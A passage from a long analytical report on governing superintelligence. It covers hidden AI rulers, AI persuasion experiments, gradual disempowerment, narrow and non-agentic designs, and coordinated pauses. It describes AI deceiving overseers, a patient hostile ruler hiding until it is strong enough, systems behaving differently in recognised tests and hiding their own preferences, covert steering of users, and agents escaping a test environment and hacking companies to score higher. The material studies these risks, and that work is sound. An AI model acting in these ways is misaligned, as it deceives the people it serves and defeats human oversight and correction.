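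They also point out that losing a freedom can be progress, as when people lost the freedom to keep slaves or to smoke in restaurants. I think these examples favour visible fences. A smoker can read the law, complain about it and vote for a party that promises to repeal it, whereas in the zoo he would just stop wanting to smoke.

Some people would see no loss in that. If all that matters is how people's lives feel to them, the protector god is close to ideal, and hiding may be a kindness because people would be upset to learn about it. This view is the best support for step 6 because it explains why unnoticed rule could be better than the same rule in the open. A reply to the LessWrong question comes close to this view. Its writer doesn't make the big decisions either way, so he would rather have a friendly AI make them than corrupt officials.

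Yudkowsky replies that people can care about facts as well as feelings. Someone may want to steer her own life, not merely believe that she does, just as she may want a lover who is a real person rather than a convincing puppet. This shows that the protector god gives many people something other than what they want, though it doesn't refute the view that only feelings matter. A ruler that wanted to respect these people's wishes couldn't deceive them about whether they steer their own lives.

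### Rost's six conditions for authority

A ruler might also make people happy without having any right to rule them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) proposes six conditions that any artificial authority would have to meet. He applies them to a fairly modest case, in which a superintelligence has one public task, such as monitoring for catastrophic risks, and lower levels of government keep all their other powers. Human institutions can override the superintelligence and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes it is trying to do its job.

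Rost finds that even this arrangement fails four of the conditions for structural reasons. He doesn't discuss machines that rule unnoticed, so the last column of the table extends his conditions to that case.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding for an open, limited superintelligence | A hidden ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory | Gives no reasons |
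| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face sanctions | Depends on technical progress | Nobody knows whom to question |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, which is uncertain | Nobody knows there is anything to shut down |
| Non-domination | People can contest and limit what it does | Fails, and needs new political theory | Fails completely |
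| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might help | Has no public limits to enforce |
| Resilience | Society copes if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help | People have no reason to prepare |

Rost's explanation is that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but other checks still work because legislators can see whether prices are rising, question its head and appoint someone else. If nobody can follow a superintelligence's reasoning or tell whether it is doing well, several checks fail together.

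He also describes how a limited authority would grow. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well. In a crisis it would exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards. The boundaries between tasks would also be unclear. This is perhaps the best support for step 5, because it suggests that an open ruler could end up with all the power even if everyone had agreed to give it much less. But it is an argument about what tends to happen, and Rost thinks independent review of the limits, or several systems that check one another, might help.

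Rost considers the objection that his conditions come from democratic theory, so a machine was bound to fail them. He replies that the conditions give varied results for existing institutions. He also discusses a more lenient standard from the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People could judge an authority's record by this standard without understanding its reasoning. A hidden ruler also fails this standard, because people can't check the record of a ruler they don't know about.

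### Why nobody could check

None of this will persuade someone who judges safety only by deaths. If a hidden ruler prevents every war and epidemic, she can call the world safe, even if the ruler is illegitimate and dominates everybody. But she still needs a way to know that the ruler is kind.

Watching can't make her sure that a hidden ruler is kind. Suppose she starts out thinking that such a ruler, if there is one, has a 50% chance of being kind, a 25% chance of being hostile and quick to attack, and a 25% chance of being hostile and patient. A patient one would keep the peace until it controlled enough factories to do without people. After a peaceful century she can rule out the quick one, so the chance that the ruler is kind rises to two in three. More years of peace won't raise it further, because a kind ruler and one that is still waiting look the same to her. She can't even tell whether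 there is a ruler, since people may just have been lucky. So even if the target has been met, it fails the third condition for coherence, which is that people can check it in time.

The builders might be able to check the system before they switched it on, but they would have to do so in secret, without the outside auditors that the White House accord requires. Everyone else would have to live under whatever system they approved. If the builders kept a way to correct it later, the real rulers would be a small group that nobody had chosen, and if they didn't, a single mistake could be permanent. A government also couldn't adopt unnoticed rule as a public target, because people would then know what to look for.

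The secret might not last either. If 80 people a year tried to destroy a city and none ever succeeded, somebody would eventually wonder why. Others might conclude that disasters don't happen any more and stop guarding against them. Yudkowsky mentions that this can happen whenever people believe help is reliable, and he doubts that lying about the help would solve much. He says that pretending help wouldn't come did not work very well for the American central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, though he allows that a superintelligence might be a better liar.

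## Finding out whether people notice when machines steer them

Whether a hidden ruler could stay hidden depends partly on how good people are at noticing a machine's influence. Nobody has built such a ruler, but researchers have used chatbots, writing assistants and shopping assistants to influence people, sometimes without telling them what the software was set up to do.

### Three things to measure

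Suppose the repair system writes to a hospital manager about a flaw, and she decides to leave it open until spring. To show that the system steered her without her noticing, we would have to find out:

- whether the message changed her decision, which requires comparing her with similar managers who got a different message;
- whether she knew that a machine had written it;
- whether she knew which way it was pushing her.

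She may know that the warnings come from a machine, but not that the minister has told it to play down the flaws his spies use. Similarly, newspaper readers may know that the paper has an owner without knowing which party he supports.

Most experiments measure only whether opinions or choices change. Experiments that ask people whether they noticed being steered also need a comparison group that wasn't steered, because some people will say a machine steered them when it didn't.

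### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI can change minds. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

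The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

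The gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, at about 50 words every 90 seconds instead of almost 300 at once. So the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how many claims it can make. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

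In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months later.

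Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess, so the experiments can't show whether people noticed that it was. The partner argued for one side, so people could easily see which way it was trying to move them, which a machine ruling in secret would also have to hide.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than using a larger model or personalizing the message, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A minister who controlled how a model was trained and instructed might therefore not need the most advanced one to gain this kind of influence.

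It isn't clear that people would be much safer if they knew they were talking to a machine. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine chatted with a partner labeled as either a human or an AI. It concludes that chatbots change such beliefs despite being seen as AI, which suggests that the AI label reduces their persuasiveness, but not by much.

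Knowing which way a machine is steering them may help people more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Suspicion seems to protect people somewhat, but they need a reason to be suspicious.

### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

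People may find influence harder to notice when they think they are expressing their own views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a later survey. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

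Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger study in March 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up almost half a point more in favour of the tests than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions also shifted.

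The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant also moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone didn't.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan adds that most denied that it had influenced them. These answers are a close but imperfect measure of whether people knew the direction of the influence. Someone who already supported the death penalty might call a suggestion in its favour balanced, and someone else might notice the slant and still think the suggestion reasonable.

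Warning people about the slant didn't reduce the shift, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which warnings did help. People judged whether tissue samples showed a disease, and those who had read that the AI could make mistakes picked up less of its bias. This may be because they could check the AI's answer by looking at the cells, whereas the essay writers had no similar way to check a view on the death penalty. A hospital manager who reads that a flaw can wait is probably more like the essay writers, unless she has an engineer who can test it.

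Noticing an influence doesn't always make people reject it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. Readers found the writers more opinionated when AI had helped. The writers objected to many such distortions, but still preferred the AI's version after learning about them.

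Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing. Given how much the effects of chatbot conversations faded over ten months, the effect of writing one essay may not last long. But people write every day, so they could be exposed to the same slant thousands of times.

### A shopping assistant that hid its purpose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured whether software changed people's choices and whether people knew which way it had pushed them. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to receive after the study. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were promoted.

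The last column in the table shows people's average score for identifying the promoted books. A person's score is the share of the books they named that were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How people chose | Chose a promoted book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
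| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

We can roughly estimate from these figures how many people were steered without noticing. Ordinary promotion by the chatbot raised the share who chose a promoted book by about 34 percentage points over neutral descriptions, so it changed the choices of at least 34 people in 100. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if the promotion changed the choices of all 22, it also changed the choices of at least 12 others who didn't notice.

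Hidden promotion was harder to notice but also less effective. It raised the share by only 14 points, while about 15% of people reported bias, so the same calculation can't prove that it steered anyone unnoticed. It probably did, though, since there is no reason to think that the people who noticed were exactly the people it steered. Salvi and colleagues' figures also imply that about 10% reported bias when the chatbot described the books neutrally, so hidden promotion aroused only slightly more suspicion than the order of a list.

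A hidden ruler might face the same trade-off, because the harder it pushed people, the more of them would notice. A superintelligence might be much better at both pushing and hiding, and we can learn little from these models about how much better. The choice in the experiment also mattered very little to people, most of whom would rather have had a dollar than the book they had chosen.

### The undisclosed test on Reddit

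Participants in these experiments knew they were being studied, which may have changed how suspicious they were. Researchers from the University of Zurich avoided this by testing people who hadn't agreed to take part. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

Their bots posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The moderators apparently hadn't noticed it themselves, although some users may have suspected a bot.

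The most obvious objection is that the users hadn't consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators also objected to the false identities and complained to the university. According to Notebookcheck, they also alleged that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched without approval to arguments tailored to each person. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, adds that the researchers told at least some of the bots to disregard ethical implications.

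According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the topic's importance made such a study "crucial". The moderators mentioned that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method harms nobody, but it can't show whether live users would notice a bot, so the researchers had a point about realism.

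Still, the objections seem right, and the false identities also weakened the science. A user who defers to a bot that claims to be a trauma counsellor may be trusting the credential rather than the argument. The university said it would not publish the results, and Reddit considered legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

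The experiment on vaccine beliefs dealt with this problem better. Its researchers also deceived people about who they were talking to, but they recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies. Such volunteers may be a little more suspicious than other people, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of having their consent.

### What happens in ordinary use

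Experiments can't show how often people lose track of their own judgement when nobody has set out to influence them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- the user may come to believe something false;
- the user leaves moral judgements to the AI;
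- the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude has written word for word.

They measured potential because a conversation rarely reveals what someone values or does afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had 100 million such conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry that risk. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

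Some users' comments suggested real harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, for instance that the police were secretly watching them, and most kept believing it. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. These figures probably miss many cases, since someone who never realises a mistake won't mention it.

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify the conversations. A small version of Claude removed the irrelevant ones, and a larger version rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that often confused "moderate" with "severe" could also reach that figure. Small errors also matter a lot when the cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone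 would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. A version of Claude may also overlook mistakes that Claude tends to make. Sharma and colleagues warn that their rates aren't precise, and the rates cover only one company's users.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, though perhaps only because different people were giving ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to these conversations and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs-up much less often when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. So people seem to object when they notice something has gone wrong, but they often don't notice.

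Flattery may be part of the reason. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science* in which 11 models agreed with users nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. People trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models "objective" or "fair".

### Losing control with nobody steering

In most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, nobody was steering the users, who had asked for the advice themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a whole society could lose control in a similar way, even without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. As AI gets better at people's jobs, it replaces them in the economy, culture and government. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. For example, a government funded by workers' taxes has to keep workers reasonably content, but it could ignore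 them more easily if its money came from a few AI companies.

The research group AI Impacts has listed a shorter argument about human inferiority. On this argument, AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to them. People will then lose control of the future, which will probably go badly for them.

The ministry could do this with its repair system. At first, engineers approve every repair. After a year without a mistake, they approve repairs in batches, and later they let the system decide which hospitals come first. Eventually it drafts the budget, and the minister signs it because nobody on his staff can improve it. Everyone knows about each step, and each is sensible by itself, but after ten years the ministry can no longer tell whether the system is doing a good job. Sharma and colleagues expect that teams of people and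 AI would first displace people working alone, so this change might look like ordinary progress for a while.

AI Impacts also gives the objection that people already have software that is far better than they are at its job, such as chess programs, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who lets her phone choose every turn still decides where to go. People can also compare rival products and stop using those they don't trust, much as they can leave a company that treats them badly.

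This is good evidence that delegation doesn't always lead to a loss of control, and a reason to be cautious about generalizing from a few overly attached chatbot users. But it concerns software with narrow tasks. The driver would be in a different position if her phone also chose her destinations, and a superintelligence would be good at choosing them. And competition protects people only if they can tell which product serves them best. If they prefer products that flatter them or decide for them, as the thumbs-up ratings suggest, companies may compete to do more of both. However, Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, and it neither discouraged disempowering answers nor strongly encouraged them.

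*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption could be wrong. For instance, workers who lose their jobs may vote for governments that restrict AI while they still have enough votes to matter.

### A study that would tell us more

So far, experiments have shown that AI can influence single choices and opinions, often briefly and sometimes without people noticing. This is far less than ruling a society, which would mean controlling many decisions for years while rivals argued for the other side. A small influence could still decide a close election. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of slanted writing assistants, told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough.

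These experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and much depends on the answer. The AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study fell to about a seventh of its original size in ten months. If it faded at a steady rate, each month's effect would be a little over 80% of the previous month's. If the effects of monthly conversations simply added up, a person would eventually move more than 70 points on a 100-point scale, which is hardly believable because most people aren't that easy to persuade. If each new conversation only renewed the effect of the first, the shift would never exceed about 13 points. A year-long experiment could show which is closer to the truth.

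The volunteers would agree in advance to use an assistant that might have an undisclosed slant, and they could leave at any time. The researchers would randomly assign a third of them an ordinary assistant, a third an assistant with a slant, and a third an assistant with the same slant and a label disclosing it. The slant should concern real decisions that do little harm if they go wrong, such as which of two local charities receives a donation each month. The researchers would record these decisions throughout the year and for six months after taking the assistants away.

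At the end, the researchers would ask everyone whether the assistant had favoured one of the charities, and which one. Answers from the group with ordinary assistants would show how often people suspect a slant that isn't there. The researchers would also have to allow for guessing, because people who had to choose without knowing would still name the right charity about half the time. If 20% of the people with a hidden slant knew which charity it favoured and the other 80% guessed, about 60% would name the right one.

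To study gradual delegation, researchers could remove the assistants for a week halfway through the study and see whether people could still make the decisions themselves. A ministry could try the same with its repair system, provided it kept enough engineers to get through the week.

Auditors could also look for a slant without relying on users to notice it. Asking the system probably wouldn't be enough. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when models chose activities for users, their answers almost never disclosed that the models' own preferences had influenced the choice. Researchers found the bias by counting the choices. An auditor could likewise give the repair system pairs of imaginary hospitals that differ only in their owner, and count how often it tells each owner that a flaw can wait. The auditor would also need records of the warnings the system had really sent, since it may behave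 better in a test it recognises.

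## Choosing a narrower target

Better audits would help people notice when a machine is steering them, but they wouldn't stop a thief from misusing it or a government from using it to get further ahead. Someone who decides that safe superintelligence is too much to ask for can still ask for less. That means giving up at least one of four things:

- *Generality.* The repair system understands software and nothing else.
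- *Autonomy.* It suggests repairs, but people install them.
- *Access.* Only a few engineers may use it.
- *Speed.* The government waits to build it until it knows how to do so safely.

For any narrower target, we can ask whether the result is still superintelligence, whether people can exploit what it produces, whether its owner can keep up with less careful rivals, and whether outsiders can check that the developer has kept to the limit.

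### Superintelligence in one field

Microsoft has mainly chosen to give up generality. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), the company's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, describes systems that focus on particular problems, mostly within one field, and have limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. Suleyman says Microsoft's system reached 85% on the difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for readers to diagnose, while human doctors reach about 20% at best. He expects a series of such specialized systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

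Like a chess engine, a system that excels only at medicine isn't superintelligent as this report uses the word, but it could still be useful to a patient who wants a diagnosis. However, the first application on Suleyman's list is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. Such a companion can't be narrow, because it has to help with whatever its user is doing.

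Making a system narrow does more to limit the damage from misuse than to prevent misuse. A system that can identify safe drug combinations can also identify lethal ones, but it can't shut down a city's power grid. Inspectors could test whether a medical system is narrow by giving it exams in other subjects. Passing them would show that it isn't narrow, but failing would be weaker evidence that it is, because the system might do better if someone reworded the questions or gave it a textbook.

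Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and says companies and governments will need to coordinate to solve this. He also rejects the idea of a race, although Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), took the launch as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in one.

### Drexler's specialists

A more detailed plan for building specialists comes from Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. He assumes that researchers already have an AI that can improve other AIs, but can't tell what it knows. They would then proceed roughly as follows:

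1. They have the AI write the smallest program that can still learn any subject. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how small a program is.) Facts and vocabulary take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest program should leave them out.
2. They teach each copy of this program a single subject and keep a record of everything they give it.
3. After each task, they restore the copy to a saved state, so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge from its work.
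4. They connect several specialists when a job needs more than one.

The plan relies on even a brilliant learner being unable to guess arbitrary facts. Nobody could work out the Spanish word for "dog" without having seen or heard any Spanish. Likewise, a repair specialist that has read only code can't plot against a minister it has never heard of. But real hospital software contains names, addresses and programmers' comments, and a superintelligent reader might infer a lot from them. Drexler accepts that such inferences can be hard to predict.

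He distinguishes superhuman learning from superhuman competence. A program that has not yet been taught anything could have the learning ability without the competence. It would be a very valuable target for theft, because whoever stole it could teach it whatever they liked.

The main objection is that people can make narrow systems general by connecting them. Drexler points out that a team of engineers can do far more than any of its members, and he concedes that people could combine specialists into a system with practically unconstrained abilities. A specialist that writes break-in programs, one that writes persuasive emails and one that plans schedules would together make a capable attacker, even if each had passed inspection. Ten specialists can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million, so inspectors couldn't test every group.

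A partial reply is to restrict what the specialists can exchange. In Drexler's design for an engineering system, they send one another formal specifications and designs, and a separate specialist talks to the user. It would be difficult to hide a plot in, for example, a table of wing dimensions. But a developer can enforce this restriction only within its own product. A customer could buy specialists from three companies and write a program to connect them, so a developer that builds specialists instead of a general system probably has to restrict access to them too.

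### Systems that explain and predict but don't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building AI that is general but not autonomous. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals, and the ability to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no ability to act beyond answering questions.

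It has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit it well. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories by weight. Suppose an engineer asks whether restarting a hospital's network will crash it. One theory of the last crash has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 10% chance of a crash. Another has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 60% chance. The inference machine therefore returns 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. A system that used only the likelier theory would have returned 10%, and the engineer might have restarted the network.

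In the ideal version, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. It also keeps no memory between questions. Predictions can still influence events, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. An engineer could ask how likely an attack on the hospital is this month if nobody acts on the forecast, and then act on the answer.

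Bengio and colleagues also consider whether a theory in the world model might contain hidden goals. The instructions for those goals would make the theory longer, and each additional bit halves its initial weight, so ten bits would divide that weight by 1,024. This is a good argument about the ideal system, but a real one would be a neural network that only approximates it. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, and acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on small theories in particular fields.

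A Scientist AI would still be superintelligent, since the definition concerns thinking rather than acting. People could use its answers to design weapons or propaganda. They could also turn it into an agent. For example, a hacker could ask which step would most likely get him into a network, take that step, report the result and ask again, or have a short program do all of this for him.

Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They would have a second copy of the system estimate the harm each answer might do and block any answer above a set level of risk, but they say laws and treaties are needed as well. Their proposal is more convincing as protection against accidents. If it worked, a superintelligence would have no goals of its own, so people wouldn't have to give it the right ones.

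A company with a non-agentic system may lose business to one whose AI does the work overnight. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of the benefits without agents. Companies that insist on agents could use a Scientist AI to check the agents' proposed actions. But Bengio and colleagues think people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, so giving up AI autonomy might only be temporary.

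### A repair system that may only propose

Suppose the government adopts this kind of limit. Its repair system reads copies of the hospitals' software on a computer with no outside connection and writes proposed repairs. Engineers decide which ones to install. Inspectors can easily check that the computer is disconnected. The system can't break into a power station by itself, whatever its goals are.

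But every proposed repair also reveals a flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Suppose 1,000 clinics receive a repair, and each week half of those still vulnerable install it. A criminal who needs two weeks to work out an attack from the repair will find 250 clinics still vulnerable, while one with an AI that needs only an hour will find nearly all 1,000 vulnerable.

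The government could hide the important repair among dozens of harmless changes, but a good AI would probably find it. The government could instead let the system install repairs everywhere overnight. This would protect the clinics much better but restore the autonomy that made the system dangerous. As a compromise, a simple program at each clinic could install only repairs that come with a checkable proof, though this approach would have the limits described earlier.

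Replacing the proposals with bare probabilities wouldn't hide the flaws either. Someone could ask how likely the first half of a program is to contain a flaw, pick the half more likely to have one, and repeat. If the answers are reliable, 20 questions are enough to find one flawed line among a million.

The engineers' approval may also be a weak safeguard. If the system proposes 500 repairs a day, an engineer working eight hours has less than a minute to review each one. A country could employ enough engineers to review them properly, but it would then fall behind a rival that didn't. Without enough engineers, the system would in effect be autonomous, even though people still approved its repairs.

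### Carlsmith's other routes

Carlsmith lists several more ways to get the main benefits without building superintelligent agents:

- agents that are only somewhat better than people at thinking but run very fast;
- people with enhanced minds, whether through biology, a connection between brain and computer, or a detailed copy of a brain running on a computer;
- in principle, animals with enhanced minds.

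People who worry mainly about agents with long-term aims could also build agents that care only about the short term, or about something other than results. A repair agent that cares only about tonight's repairs has little reason to hide a copy of itself for next year, but it might still attack a rival's power stations tonight if the minister told it to.

Carlsmith accepts that these routes may be slower or more expensive. How much the delay matters depends on what else takes time. Suppose a cure needs two years of thought and six years of trials. A researcher who thinks 100 times as fast finishes the thinking in about a week. A superintelligence might finish it in an hour, but patients would get the cure only a week sooner. Finding flaws in software is mostly thinking, so a superintelligence would have a much bigger advantage in that work. A hundred thousand fast agents working together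 might count as a superintelligence, even if none of them does individually. Inspectors would then have to count copies as well as test them.

Carlsmith distinguishes these ways of *avoiding* the alignment problem from *handling* it, which means building superintelligent agents but using them only where that is safe. For example, a government might confine an agent to a locked computer and have it only prove theorems. The government would then have to leave the agent there while other governments put their agents to work.

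### Keeping new systems from the public

Developers can also build the most capable systems but let few people use them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Elon Musk has suggested something similar for the whole industry. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research is unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

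Governments can enforce this, at least for a while. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

But a system can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The public wasn't using those agents. Restricting access also doesn't stop the developer's own lead from growing.

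### Postponement as a target

If none of these limits is good enough, people can wait. That means going without superintelligence for now, but "not until we can do it safely" is a consistent target, and people are meeting it today. Carlsmith would accept a delay if necessary, but asks how long people could maintain it.

Later in July, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they didn't call for a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow progress alone.

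Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI has begun to help build its successors, and the July break-ins showed what misaligned agents might do. He proposed that:

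- every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training and safety practices;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

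Any delay needs a rule for ending it. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. A fixed period is easy to check, but it ends whether or not the researchers have succeeded. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that a developer pause certain work each time a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers be told. This pause could end when the developer fixes the problem, but it would depend on tests that a clever system might recognise. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus and public support, which would take longest and might never come.

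Delay also leads to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. People who are ill now could reasonably object to an indefinite delay, even if they would accept a two-year one.

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this assumes good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He also objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, under standards he considers "woefully inadequate", and so encourages others to race.

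### Whether rivals would wait

The usual objection to waiting is that a less careful developer will build superintelligence first. Suppose a careful developer's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's would have a 40% chance, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%. If the careful developer waits two years, the risk from its own system falls to 15%, but the rival's chance of finishing first might rise to 40%, which would raise the total risk to 25%. If the rival waits too and its chance of finishing first stays at 10%, the total falls to 17.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei wants an agreement rather than a pause by his company alone.

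Whether an agreement would last depends on what each developer wants. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer.

| | Rival waits | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If getting ahead of a waiting rival is worth 4, the developer does better by continuing, whether or not the rival waits. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the laboratories' situation. An agreement to wait then needs a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it. If getting ahead is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds, the developer prefers to wait as long as it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to wait too.

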